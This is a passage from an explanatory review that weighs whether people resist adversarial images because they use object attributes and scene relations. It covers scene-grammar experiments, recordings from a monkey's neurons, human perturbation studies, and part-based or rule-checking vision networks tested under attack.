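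Võ and Jeremy Wolfe looked for these two kinds of rule in brain activity in 2013. An object that did not belong in a scene produced a negative electrical response roughly 300 to 400 milliseconds after it appeared, similar to the response to a word that makes no sense in its sentence. An object that belonged in the scene but was in a mildly odd place produced a later positive response, similar to the response to a grammatical error. A beer bottle hovering in mid-air produced the early response but not the late one. So the brain responds differently to a wrong object than to a wrong place. But people can often recognise an object in less than 300 milliseconds, so these signals are better evidence that people register violations of scene grammar than that scene grammar helps them recognise objects.

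### Near the plate, or on the plate

Forks often appear near plates. A system could use this with a table of how often pairs of objects appear in the same picture, without recording where either object is. To tell that a particular fork is lying on a particular plate, however, a viewer must locate both objects and compare their positions. The "inter-object relations" in the theory of Yu and colleagues could be either how often objects appear together or how they are positioned in a particular picture.

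There is evidence that both the presence of related objects and their arrangement help people recognise a thing. Davenport, in *Context in object and scene perception*, found that people perceive an object more accurately when a related object is in the picture, whether or not the two suit the setting. Co-occurrence alone could explain that result. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, showed people groups of objects in either proper or improper spatial relations. People recognised the individual objects faster and with fewer errors when the relations were proper. Co-occurrence cannot explain this difference, since the objects were the same in both arrangements. Clear objects also helped people to identify ambiguous ones nearby.

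Hafri and Firestone (2021) argue in *The Perception of Relations* that the visual system detects relations between objects automatically, much as it detects colour and shape, and sorts them into types such as containment (an apple in a bowl) and support (a bowl on a table). On this view, a person sees that the apple is in the bowl without needing to infer it from the positions of the two objects.

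In one search task, participants watched a rapid stream of pictures for a target, such as a phone in a basket. They responded by mistake more often to a knife in a cup than to a marker on a rubbish bin, although the knife and cup look nothing like the phone and basket. They seem to have registered "one thing inside another" as a category, even though the task did not require it and doing so led to errors.

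Other relations, such as left and right, are much harder to see. In a display of paired shapes from Franconeri and colleagues (2012), most people have to check the pairs one by one to find those with the grey shape on the left. Left and right may be difficult because they seldom affect how objects interact, whereas containment and support determine what happens when somebody picks up a bowl. If so, people see a limited set of relations quickly and have to work out the rest.

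Even if people perceive a relation automatically, that would not show that they use it to identify objects. Someone who responds to the knife in the cup has seen the relation correctly but is wrong about both objects. Bar and Ullman's experiment comes closer to testing Yu and colleagues' theory, because it measured recognition of the objects themselves.

### People and models in scenes that break the rules

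In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), Bomatter and colleagues tested people and computer models on the same images, covering several of these violations. They used a 3D simulator to make pictures of household rooms with objects from 36 categories. They could lift an object into the air, change its size or move it to a room where it didn't belong, while controlling the rest of the scene. They also built a model that processes the object and the whole scene separately, then combines the two using attention, the mechanism by which transformers weigh parts of the input against each other. It was about as accurate as people and handled the odd scenes better than the other models they tested.

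Equal accuracy doesn't mean the model used the same relations as people. The rooms were also artificial, and the comparison predates today's vision-language models.

An earlier kind of model makes it easier to see how context enters the calculation. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) divided low-resolution photographs into segments and used a conditional random field to score every possible set of labels for the whole picture. The score adds up how well each segment's label fits its appearance and how well the labels of each pair of segments go together. The model chooses the set with the highest total, so a blue smear that could be sky or water may be labelled water because the segment beside it looks like a boat. They used low-resolution pictures because recognising these accurately requires context, and they compared the model with people on the same kind of picture.

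When a vision system uses every object in a scene to help identify the others, one misplaced object can disrupt recognition of the rest. In 2018 Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted an elephant into different parts of a photograph of a living room. The object detectors of the time sometimes stopped detecting other objects in the room or changed their labels, even for some objects that the elephant did not touch. The students Biederman tested had no such trouble recognising the normal objects in a scene with a misplaced one.

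### When the scene matters most

Most of these experiments compare a fitting scene with an unfitting one, so they cannot show how much the right surroundings help and how much the wrong ones hurt. Palmer's results for objects shown without a scene suggest that both effects occur. Biederman and colleagues also mention an unpublished experiment in which some objects had no background. Normal surroundings made an object slightly easier to detect than it was alone, as long as they did not camouflage it, and violations made it harder.

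The scene should matter less the more clearly the viewer can see the object. The odds calculation used earlier for attributes also works here, with the scene setting the prior odds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hairdryer is 20 times as likely as a drill in a bathroom. If a blurred shape favours "drill" by 2 to 1, the combined odds of a drill are 2 × 1/20 = 1/10, and the viewer should say "hairdryer". If a sharp view favours "drill" by 1,000 to 1, the odds are 1,000 × 1/20 = 50, and the viewer should say "drill" despite the bathroom. So when there really is a drill in the bathroom, the scene misleads a viewer who sees only a blurred shape.

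On a road, distance blurs objects. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide spans about 0.3 degrees of the visual field at 150 metres and about 3 degrees at 15 metres. From far away, a driver may take a reddish dot for a stop sign mainly because it stands at a junction. Close up, in decent light, the driver can usually recognise the sign from the red octagon alone.

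## Are attributes and relations the reason people resist adversarial images?

Yu and colleagues say people resist adversarial images because they use attributes and relations, and cite one study for each. People do use both to recognise things in ordinary pictures, but something else could be protecting them from adversarial ones. For example, a driver who can recognise a nearby stop sign from its red octagon alone may not need the junction around it to recognise the sign in an adversarial image.

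### The two studies behind the claim

For attributes, they cite an eye-tracking study by van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Forty-five people looked at 420 ordinary photographs from 12 categories, such as dogs, snakes, trains and beds. In half the trials, they saw a photograph for 150 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and picked its category. In the other half, they saw it for three seconds and rated how arousing and pleasant it was.

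The researchers compared people's gaze with saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. They divided each image into 16 blocks and checked whether people's early gaze and the map's peak fell in the same block, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. The two coincided for 11.67% of the images with ResNet-18, a standard network, and for 17.14% with vNet, whose units cover larger and larger regions from layer to layer, roughly as neurons do along the brain's visual pathway.

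None of the photographs was adversarial, and van Dyck and colleagues did not change any object's attributes or surroundings. In their introduction, they describe shape as people's most important cue, citing the 1988 word-learning experiments by Landau, Smith and Jones. They also list relations between objects as a cue, such as houses standing beside streets, but add that networks learn to use context too, which weakens the contrast Yu and colleagues want to draw between people and machines. The closest they came to testing attributes was giving each image a shape score and a texture score, which correlated with people's accuracy at only 0.02 and 0.04. The scores describe whole images, though, so they hardly count against the idea that people use an object's shape.

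For relations, Yu and colleagues cite Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues (2023), *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*. Thirty-six people read the name of a category, such as "flowers", then watched six photographs in quick succession and said whether one of them matched the name. Each photograph lasted 13, 40, 80 or 160 milliseconds. People did better than chance even at 13 milliseconds, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5, and improved with longer durations.

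Sörensen and colleagues wanted to know what kind of network behaves like this. Networks that processed each photograph separately were too good, outperforming people at every speed except the slowest. The best match up to 80 milliseconds came from networks that carried activity over from one photograph to the next through lateral recurrence, meaning connections between units in the same layer. These networks also did better with adaptation, which makes a unit respond less if it has recently been active. In the simpler of the two versions tested, the suppression s and the response a change at each step t as follows:

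sₜ = 0.96 sₜ₋₁ + 0.04 aₜ₋₁, and aₜ = max(0, inputₜ − 0.7 sₜ).

If the input stays at 1, the response starts at 1 and falls towards 1/1.7, or about 0.59. Units that responded to the old photograph are therefore at a disadvantage when a new one appears, so the new photograph stands out.

The "lateral" connections in these networks join units, not objects in a scene. The experiment concerns how people separate one photograph from the next. Sörensen and colleagues did not vary how the objects within a photograph related to one another, and they used no adversarial images. So neither study tests Yu and colleagues' causal claim.

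### Resisting an attack on a single object

If people withstood attacks by noticing how objects relate, they should struggle when a picture contains only one object. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested something close to this in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks and humans*. They used 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects, and preferred single objects to scenery. Two kinds of attack made the network VGG-19 label every picture a gibbon. A third set of pictures had random noise strong enough to cause the same mistake.

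Fourteen people lay in a brain scanner and saw each picture for 300 milliseconds. They pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same group, animate or inanimate, as the one before. Their accuracy was 97.5% for clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% for the two attacks, and 99.2% for random noise. The differences were not statistically significant, and people responded equally fast in all four conditions.

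This test was easy because a human face that looked like a gibbon would still be animate, so the attack could have succeeded completely on half of the pictures without changing the correct answer. But people also sorted the 24 inanimate objects with little trouble, without a background scene such as a street or kitchen to help them. Unhurried viewers in the naming experiments described earlier also resisted perturbations on photographs dominated by one animal. Relations between objects therefore cannot be the general reason people resist adversarial images, although they may help when an object is hard to see.

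Shape, colour and the relations between parts are harder to dismiss, because even a picture of a single object has them. A face, for example, has its eyes above its mouth. But a viewer has to work out these properties from the same altered picture that misleads the network. If a perturbation of 8 steps out of 255 can change a network's label, it might equally change a viewer's estimate of an object's shape. Saying that people succeed because they go by shape therefore assumes that their perception of shape is robust, without explaining why.

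Han and colleagues suspected that the brain registers the perturbation at first and corrects for it later. For each brain region, they measured how much the activity differed between every pair of pictures, giving a 48 × 48 table. They made similar tables for the layers of VGG-19 and compared the two sets. In several regions, the brain's tables for attacked pictures weakly but significantly resembled the network's tables for clean ones, whereas the brain's tables for clean and randomly noisy pictures did not.

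The idea of a later correction is plausible, but the scans are weak evidence for it. If the brain and the network process ordinary pictures alike, the two should have matched best on clean pictures, and they did not. The brain's table for clean pictures also did not resemble its table for the same pictures with random noise, so measurement error probably hid much of the signal. Each scanning run contained only one kind of picture, so differences between runs could be mistaken for differences between kinds of noise.

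### Attacking a monkey's neurons

Electrodes give a much clearer signal than a scanner. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked individual recording sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects. Its neurons respond to complex features, and other parts of the brain can read an object's category from their combined activity.

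For a site whose response to image x is r(x), Guo and colleagues define its sensitivity as

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + d)|, with ‖d‖₂ ≤ ε.

They averaged this over many images and divided by the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean images. The result is dimensionless, so they could compare neurons with units in the second-to-last layer of a network.

To find the maximum, the researchers built a substitute for the neurons, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with extra weights that predicted the responses of 21 sites. They calculated the perturbations that should change each site's response the most and showed the monkey both clean and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each. They counted the electrical spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appeared and retrained the substitute on the results. They repeated this process daily for six days, using new images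 each day.

The monkey's neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the common belief that primate vision is more robust. They were slightly more sensitive, however, than units in two adversarially trained networks. The attacks on the networks used their true gradients, while those on the neurons used an approximation, so the comparison can only understate the neurons' relative sensitivity.

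The neurons responded even to perturbations with a budget of 1 in the p = 2 measure. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a larger change (√3, or about 1.73). Spread evenly over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a budget of 1 changes each value by less than one brightness step out of 255. Online participants who tried to tell perturbed images of this kind from clean ones were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

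Larger perturbations could override a site's preferences, such as one site's weak response to dogs. On average, a budget of about 4 made sites respond as strongly to images from their least preferred category as to images from their favourite one. At a budget of 10, the altered images produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category, though they usually did not look like members of that category. Elsayed and colleagues used a budget about five times as large on hurried people (48.7 in this measure, by Guo and colleagues' conversion).

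Guo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why perception seems robust when the neurons behind it are this sensitive. Perception may not be robust, and nobody has yet attacked it well enough to show this. Or the brain may correct the errors when it combines many neurons, or at some later stage. Each perturbation in their experiment targeted one site, whereas an attacker who wants to change what an animal sees has to shift many neurons in a consistent direction with an equally small perturbation. Combining neurons could therefore provide some protection without any knowledge of what dogs or stop signs are like.

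The data come from 21 sites in one monkey, so the exact ranking of neurons and networks may not generalise. But at least at the level of single units, adversarial training was enough for the networks to match the neurons with a single forward pass, no eye movements and no separate store of knowledge about objects.

### More time to process a picture

Many researchers suspect that recurrent processing protects people from adversarial images. According to van Dyck and colleagues, activity takes about 150 milliseconds to sweep forward through the visual areas, and then later areas increasingly send signals back to earlier ones. They cite studies in which recurrence seemed to help with ordinary images that the brain takes longer to recognise and that feedforward networks tend to get wrong. If a perturbation pushes the first impression of a dog towards "cat", later processing might use the rest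 of the picture to correct it.

The spike counts in the monkey experiment stopped at 170 milliseconds, so they mostly excluded any such correction. Elsayed and colleagues' results are also consistent with one, since their perturbations did not reliably sway people's slowest responses.

Other results fit less well, because extra viewing time evidently does not protect people from every attack. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, the attack still reduced people's accuracy somewhat. Gaziv and colleagues used stronger perturbations, which were about equally disruptive at every viewing time they tested.

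There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Sörensen and colleagues point out that some feedforward networks are equivalent to recurrent ones. A recurrent network that runs for eight steps performs the same calculation as a deeper feedforward network that repeats the same weights eight times, so an attacker can compute a gradient through all eight steps. Recurrence may help a brain use its neurons efficiently and keep improving its answer, but it is not in itself an obstacle to attack.

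Recurrence is compatible with an explanation based on attributes and relations, because feedback could be how the brain uses a scene to reinterpret an object. It would be an alternative explanation only if it protected people in some other way, such as by averaging out errors over time. Existing experiments don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Where people look, and how sharply they see

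People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, which moves several times a second. An attacker who computes a perturbation for an evenly sharp picture has therefore optimised it for a view that no person ever has.

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports that this kind of mismatch helps networks. When an image is transformed to imitate foveation, the concentration of vision on one region, a network still recognises the object, but the perturbation loses much of its effect. The paper leaves human robustness unexplained and suggests only tentatively that fixation on salient regions and blurred surroundings may contribute. An attacker can also account for the blur when computing the perturbation, as Elsayed and colleagues did.

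Eye movements do not seem to be essential. Accuracy stayed high when Han and colleagues told participants to keep looking at a cross in the centre and showed each picture for 300 milliseconds. The uneven sharpness of human vision could still have helped, because the pictures were 9 degrees wide and a circle of sharp vision 5 degrees across would cover only about a quarter of each one.

In the gaze study by van Dyck and colleagues, people classified 60 of the photographs perfectly while ResNet-18 and vNet, both trained from scratch, got them wrong. If the networks failed because they relied on the wrong regions, their saliency maps should have differed more from people's gaze on these photographs than on the 145 that people and networks all got right. The researchers found no such effect. The photographs were ordinary and the maps rather coarse, but the result doesn't support the idea that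 people do better because they look in better places.

### Noise and filtering

Before a picture reaches the areas that recognise objects, the eye and the early visual cortex filter it at several scales. This might remove the faint patterns that an attack depends on. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that multiscale filtering and the eye's uneven sampling both made networks more robust to small perturbations. It suggests that these mechanisms may partly explain why primates resist small perturbations, and speculates that something like an anomaly detector deals with large ones. Direct electrical connections between cells in the retina may also support robust perception, judging by the title of a more recent paper, *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries along the visual hierarchy* (2026).

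The monkey recordings limit how much filtering can explain. Guo and colleagues attacked neurons that they describe as roughly six anatomical stages into the visual system, and even perturbations that people could hardly detect changed the neurons' responses. Early filtering may weaken such perturbations, but it does not remove them.

Neural noise might hide whatever effect of an attack remains, but it doesn't make that effect smaller. A neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same picture, so a small shift caused by an attack can disappear among random ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence for "dog" is on average 2 standard deviations of noise above the point at which a viewer would say "cat". The viewer is then wrong 2.3% of the time, and a perturbation that lowers the evidence by half a standard deviation raises this to 6.7%. A viewer without noise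 would make no mistakes in either case. A perturbation of 2.5 standard deviations would fool the noiseless viewer every time and the noisy one 69% of the time, so noise makes errors increase gradually with the size of the perturbation instead of all at once.

The brain's own noise could protect people more effectively while they learn. A brain cannot learn to use a cue that is always fainter than that noise, so it has to tell dogs from cats by larger differences. An ordinary network has no such limit and can use any pattern that improves its score.

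### What people have learned from

Experience could also determine which cues a viewer relies on. A child sees a cup from all sides, in changing light, while picking it up and drinking from it. A network trained on ImageNet learns from separate photographs with one label each. A faint pattern that happens to go with cups in photographs may help the network classify them without helping the child recognise a cup.

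Buckner discusses 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showing that networks do use such patterns. The researchers trained networks only on adversarial images, and these networks then classified ordinary photographs well, so the perturbations must have contained information useful for recognising real objects. When the researchers stripped the training pictures of the patterns that attackers exploit, the resulting networks were harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Buckner considers two reasons why people do not use these patterns. Their eyesight may not be sharp enough, or they may be unable to grasp fine features spread across a whole image.

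If this is right, people resist an attack largely because they never relied on the cues it changes. Attributes such as overall shape would still matter, because people would use them instead. But noticing that the shape contradicts another cue would play no part, because the other cue would have no influence.

Seeing more photographs is unlikely to have the same effect as richer experience. In the study by van Dyck and colleagues, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet classified 95.48% of the photographs correctly, compared with 89.96% for people and 70.48% for the same network trained from scratch. But the pretrained network's saliency maps agreed least with where people looked. Adversarial training changes a network's sensitivity much more, but children don't learn from adversarial examples, so people must become resilient in some other way.

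### Attacking a brain without its gradient

People may seem resilient partly because the attacks on them are weak. Without access to a gradient, an attacker could in principle estimate one by changing one pixel value at a time and checking whether the person's answer changes. At one second per trial, a single estimate for an image with 150,528 values would take almost 42 hours. Each trial would also need many repetitions, because a small change rarely alters an answer.

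Attackers therefore use substitutes, and their success depends heavily on how good the substitute is. In the monkey experiment, the smallest perturbations had 2.7 times as much effect on the neurons on the sixth day as on the second, after the training data had grown from 20,000 to 100,000 samples. The effect grew because the researchers' attacks had improved, not because the neurons had weakened.

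An attacker who uses a model as a substitute for the brain can also be misled into making tiny changes that the brain ignores, even if the model does well on ordinary pictures. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) tested networks fitted to brain recordings. Those based on ordinary networks were highly sensitive even to the smallest perturbations tested, while those based on adversarially trained networks were much more stable. The models differed more in sensitivity than in how well they predicted the brain's responses.

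This helps to explain why Gaziv and colleagues needed adversarially trained networks to mislead people. It cannot explain the whole difference between people and machines, because attacks built on substitutes also work on ordinary networks, including many attacks that people resist. Guo and colleagues propose using the same loop with people as with the monkey, showing them perturbed images, retraining the substitute on their mistakes, and attacking again. If the perturbations needed to mislead people kept shrinking, there would be less resilience for attributes and relations to explain.

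### An experiment that could decide

To test whether relations cause resilience, researchers would have to disrupt those relations and see whether attacks then mislead people more. They could do this with computer-rendered scenes. A cup, for example, could have its handle on the side or underneath, and could stand on a kitchen table or float above a road, which gives four kinds of picture. People would see each kind without a perturbation and with perturbations of several sizes, and would name the object by choosing from a list that includes both the true label and the attacker's.

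The perturbations should come from adversarially trained networks, because people resist perturbations from ordinary networks so well that a difference would be hard to detect. Each picture would need its own perturbation, since one designed for a normal cup might stop working when the handle is moved. The experiment would also need flipped perturbations as a control, like those Elsayed and colleagues used.

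Relations protect people from an attack only if it reduces their odds of naming an object correctly by a larger factor when the relations are broken. Lower accuracy on the broken pictures is not enough, because people find strange objects and scenes harder even without an attack. Comparing percentage-point drops in accuracy can also mislead. Suppose people name 95% of the intact objects and 80% of the broken ones correctly, which is odds of 19 to 1 and 4 to 1. If an attack halves the odds in both cases, accuracy falls by 4.5 points to 90.5% for the intact objects and by 13.3 points to 66.7% for the broken ones, although the attack has weakened the evidence equally.

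The competing explanations predict different results.

| Suggested source of resilience | When the attack should do more harm |
|---|---|
| Relations between parts | The object's parts are in the wrong places |
| Relations between objects | The object is in the wrong scene or position |
| Recurrent processing | A masking pattern cuts off further processing |
| Limited sharpness of vision | The picture is small enough to fit within sharp central vision |
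| The attacker's poor model of people | The researchers use a better substitute network |

Several of these could be true at once, so the experiment should also vary masking, picture size and the substitute network. The same method would work for an attribute such as colour. Researchers could attack images of yellow and blue bananas and check whether the attack works better on the blue ones.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If accuracy were around 90% in all conditions, it would need roughly 1,800 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 percentage points between two attack effects. This estimate ignores differences between people and between pictures, which would raise it. With 200 participants, 1,800 answers would mean nine pictures each per condition, which is feasible online.

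## Do networks that use shape, parts or human-like features resist attack?

Researchers can test whether machines can borrow the human method before they know why people resist attacks. They have built networks that look for parts, obey rules about attributes or learn to rely on the same features as people, and then attacked them. For each network they report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right when an attacker may change every image within a set limit. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. If an attack fails on 60% of the images, a better attack may succeed on some of those, so the true figure is at most 60%.

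Adversarial training makes such a large difference by itself that a human-like network needs comparing with an ordinary one that had the same training.

### Scoring an object by how its parts join

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, took their inspiration from Biederman's theory, though their parts are heads, legs and wings instead of geons. Their system, ROCK, starts with a network that learns to label each point of a 28 × 28 map of the image as "bird head", "cat leg", "background" and so on. A fixed procedure then scores every category. It keeps the largest connected region for each part and checks which regions touch, because a bird's head, for example, should join its torso. The score for a category is

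S = Σ Nᵣ Pᵣ / Σ Nᵣ.

Here r is a rule such as "head joins torso", and Nᵣ is how many times that join occurs in the training images. Pᵣ is the network's confidence, summed over all the points in the two parts. The numerator includes only the rules that the image satisfies, while the denominator includes all the rules for the category.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training images contain 800 joins between a bird's head and torso and 200 between a torso and wing. In a new image the head touches the torso, with a summed confidence of 300, but no wing is visible. "Bird" then scores 800 × 300 / 1,000 = 240. The missing wing lowers the score only a little because wings are often hidden. If an attack separated the head from the torso, the score would drop to zero.

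The test for whether two regions touch gives a yes-or-no result, so a slight change to the pixels usually doesn't change the result or give the attacker a gradient to follow. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore designed five adaptive attacks on the rest of the computation. Some scrambled the part labels or pushed them towards those of another image, and one ignored the touching test and attacked the remaining score.

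Without adversarial training, ROCK was more robust than ordinary networks only at very small budgets. On Pascal-Part-C, which has ten categories, its accuracy was 80.7% on clean images and 23.3% under AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255. An ordinary network with the same backbone (the main body of layers) scored 80.0% and 3.9%. At 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, ROCK's accuracy fell to 5.7% and the ordinary network's to zero.

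Adversarial training helped both kinds of network, and ROCK stayed ahead by a margin that depended on the training method. On PartImageNet-C, which has 125 categories, the standard method gave ROCK an accuracy of 11.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 10.4% for the ordinary network. With a more elaborate method, which also penalises a network for producing different outputs on clean and attacked images, the figures were 17.3% and 9.7%.

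Some of this lead may not be real. In one test on Pascal-Part-C, ROCK without adversarial training kept 52.3% accuracy against a black-box attack with a budget of 8/255. But AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 5.7% with a budget of only 2/255. Every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so ROCK's true accuracy at 8/255 was at most 5.7%. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, which has the same lead author as the ROCK paper, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that ROCK's robustness may have been overestimated because one of its steps has no gradient.

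The same doubt applies to the evidence on which component helps. With perturbations of 1/255 on Pascal-Part-C, a version that labelled whole objects kept 14.4% accuracy under the researchers' own attacks. Labelling parts without checking how they joined raised this to 19.4%, and the full system kept 28.2%. The relations between parts seem to account for much of the gain, but the step that checks whether parts touch also blocks the gradient, so the attacks may have been weaker against the full system.

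Most of the gain also did not depend on human knowledge about parts. For 45 categories, Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the human labels with parts that an algorithm found by itself. These parts had no names, so the researchers accepted a join as a rule if it appeared in 90% of a category's images. At 1/255, this version kept 19.6% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for the human-labelled version and 8.0% for the best ordinary network. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 61.0% compared with 69.1%.

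### Letting a small classifier learn the arrangement

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a part-based model in which every step has a gradient, which makes it much easier to attack properly. One network marks the parts, and a tiny classifier identifies the object from the resulting map alone. In one version, the classifier receives five numbers for each part: how strongly it is present, the two coordinates of its centre, and its approximate height and width. The classifier can learn from these numbers that a head belongs at one end of a body, without being given that rule.

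Both networks train together on the loss

(1 − c) × classification loss + c × part-labelling loss,

where c sets how much the part labels count. During adversarial training, the attack targets the classification loss. For the final test, Sitawarin and colleagues used AutoAttack at 8/255. They also tried attacks that first corrupted the part map and then continued against the whole model, but none of these did better than AutoAttack.

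On 11 broad categories from PartImageNet, the part-based model scored 86.5% on clean images and 39.2% under attack, while a ResNet-50 trained the same way scored 74.7% and 37.7%. The improvement was almost entirely in clean accuracy. Without the part labels, the same architecture scored 78.1% on clean images and 39.9% under attack, so the labels raised clean accuracy by 8.4 points but did not improve robustness.

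That result need not contradict the paper's title, because Sitawarin and colleagues deliberately chose a value of c that gave roughly the same robust accuracy as the ResNet-50. They claim that part labels improve the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. When they adjusted the training so that both networks scored about 91% on clean images, the part-based model scored 24.1% under attack and the ResNet-50 scored 7.7%. They did not repeat the test without labels at that setting in the main experiments, so it is unclear how much of this larger gain comes from the labels.

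The part labels need not be precise, because models that learned only the centre point of each part were about as robust as those that learned its full outline. The benefit may not be specific to parts. *Feature Averaging* (2024) reports theory and experiments in which more detailed labels of another kind also improved robustness.

### Part labels for the whole of ImageNet

These experiments used small collections of images because outlining parts by hand takes a lot of work. For PartImageNet++, a dataset first published in 2024, 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts. The dataset covers 100 images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and includes some outlines from the older PartImageNet. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a network on these outlines and used it to label the parts in the remaining training images.

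Their classifier is an ordinary ResNet-50 with extra layers during training. These layers are trained to predict the part map at three resolutions from the network's internal activity, which pushes the network to represent parts. The researchers then remove them. The finished classifier does not name parts or check how they fit together, so its results show whether learning about parts helps, but not whether checking their arrangement does.

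The gain was small. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, the part-trained network had 39.1% accuracy and the ordinary one 38.1%. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about one point, which is as large as the gain. The part-trained network did somewhat better against a type of attack that neither network was trained on, with 24.3% accuracy compared with 21.6% at a budget of 2 in the p = 2 measure.

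Better training of the ordinary network had a larger effect than the part labels. With improved training alone, Li, Liu and colleagues reached the 38.1%, while the best ResNet-50 released by other researchers scored 36.6%. The benefit of the labels also depended on how the researchers used them. Three simpler versions, with fewer resolutions or without certain connections between the extra layers, scored only about 37%, less than the ordinary network.

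The table compares adversarially trained part-based networks with ordinary ones that had the same kind of training. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Part-based network | Test images | Budget | Part-based | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCK, standard adversarial training | 125 categories | 8/255 | 51.6%, 11.8% | 50.9%, 10.4% |
| ROCK, elaborate adversarial training | 125 categories | 8/255 | 54.5%, 17.3% | 53.5%, 9.7% |
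| Sitawarin and colleagues, similar robustness | 11 categories | 8/255 | 86.5%, 39.2% | 74.7%, 37.7% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, similar clean accuracy | 11 categories | 8/255 | 90.8%, 24.1% | 90.6%, 7.7% |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 categories | 4/255 | 67.8%, 39.1% | 67.1%, 38.1% |

The part-based network is ahead in every row, but in the largest test its lead under attack is only one point. Part labels may help most when a network has few images to learn from, but the methods also differ in other ways, so we cannot confirm this from the table.

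### When the label has to match the attributes

Another approach compares the label with separately detected attributes. Gürel and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, did this for 12 types of traffic sign. They ran attribute detectors alongside the main classifier and connected the outputs with logical rules. Each sign had a preventative rule, such as "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon", and a permissive rule, such as "if it is an octagon, it is a stop sign". By contrast, many signs have a round border, so detecting one can rule out a stop sign but cannot tell one round sign from another.

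Bayes' rule shows when such a detector helps. Let t be the probability that the octagon detector fires at a stop sign, and f the probability that it fires at any other sign. The odds of a stop sign are multiplied by t/f if the detector fires, and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) if it doesn't.

For a permissive rule, Gürel and colleagues want a detector that rarely fires at the wrong sign. With invented values of t = 0.6 and f = 0.01, firing multiplies the odds by 60, while not firing multiplies them by only about 0.4. A preventative rule needs a detector that almost always fires at the right sign. With t = 0.99 and f = 0.3, firing multiplies the odds by only 3.3, but not firing divides them by 70.

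An attack changes both probabilities, and the detector is useful only while t is above f. Suppose an attacker wants a car to mistake a speed-limit sign for a stop sign and can raise f from 0.01 to 0.6. Firing is then no evidence of a stop sign, since t/f = 0.6/0.6 = 1, and a system that still multiplies the odds by 60 would help the attacker. Designers therefore have to estimate t and f under attack, including attacks by people who know about the detector.

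It also helps if the same change cannot fool both the detector and the classifier. In Gürel and colleagues' pipeline, the octagon detector uses only the pixels along the sign's border, so a sticker in the middle would not affect it. A digital perturbation spread over the whole image would alter the pixels that both the detector and the classifier use.

Some systems use an object's parts only to detect attacks. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, Freitas and colleagues (2020) used a network to find an object's parts and treated the image as an attack if the parts did not fit the label. That system was never tested against an adaptive attacker, who would try to change the parts and the label together.

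Concept-based models go further and make the label depend entirely on attributes that people can name. Such a model might first estimate whether a sign is red, has eight sides and carries the word "STOP", then choose a label from those estimates. This makes its reasoning easier to inspect, but an attacker can still target the estimates.

The part-based models are concept-based in this sense, with parts as the concepts, and attackers were able to change those concepts. Successful attacks on the model of Sitawarin and colleagues gave most of the object's pixels the wrong part label but left the outlines of the parts largely intact. For instance, a region could keep the shape of a dog's head but be labelled as part of another animal. An attacker could in principle also change the concepts without changing the final label, which would mislead anyone who relied on the concepts to explain that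 label.

### Training networks to be more like people

Robustness and a preference for shape often occur together, but it is unclear whether one causes the other. Li, Wang and colleagues found that, when shown the shape of a person with the texture of a dog, ROCK chose the person 45.9% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 22.8%. Adversarial training can have a similar effect without any part labels. Li, Liu and colleagues report that it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs repainted in various artistic styles from 6.9% to 12.5%, while part labels alone raised it only to 7.4%. So robust training can make a network rely more on shape, but this does not show that relying on shape makes it robust. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on repainted photographs to increase their use of shape, and the networks coped better with noise and other distortions, though this is an easier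 test than a deliberate attack.

Adversarial training also brought the network's mistakes closer to people's. Li, Liu and colleagues measured error consistency, which is 0 if a network and a person make mistakes on the same images only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if their mistakes are always on the same images. Part labels raised it from 0.195 to 0.204, adversarial training to 0.252, and both together to 0.261.

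Other researchers copy the brain's structure. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, describe networks with more realistic neurons, recurrent connections, or layers that correspond to areas of the visual cortex. They think the approach is promising but conclude that such networks are still far less accurate overall than conventional ones. The filtering and uneven sampling mentioned earlier improved resistance mainly to small perturbations.

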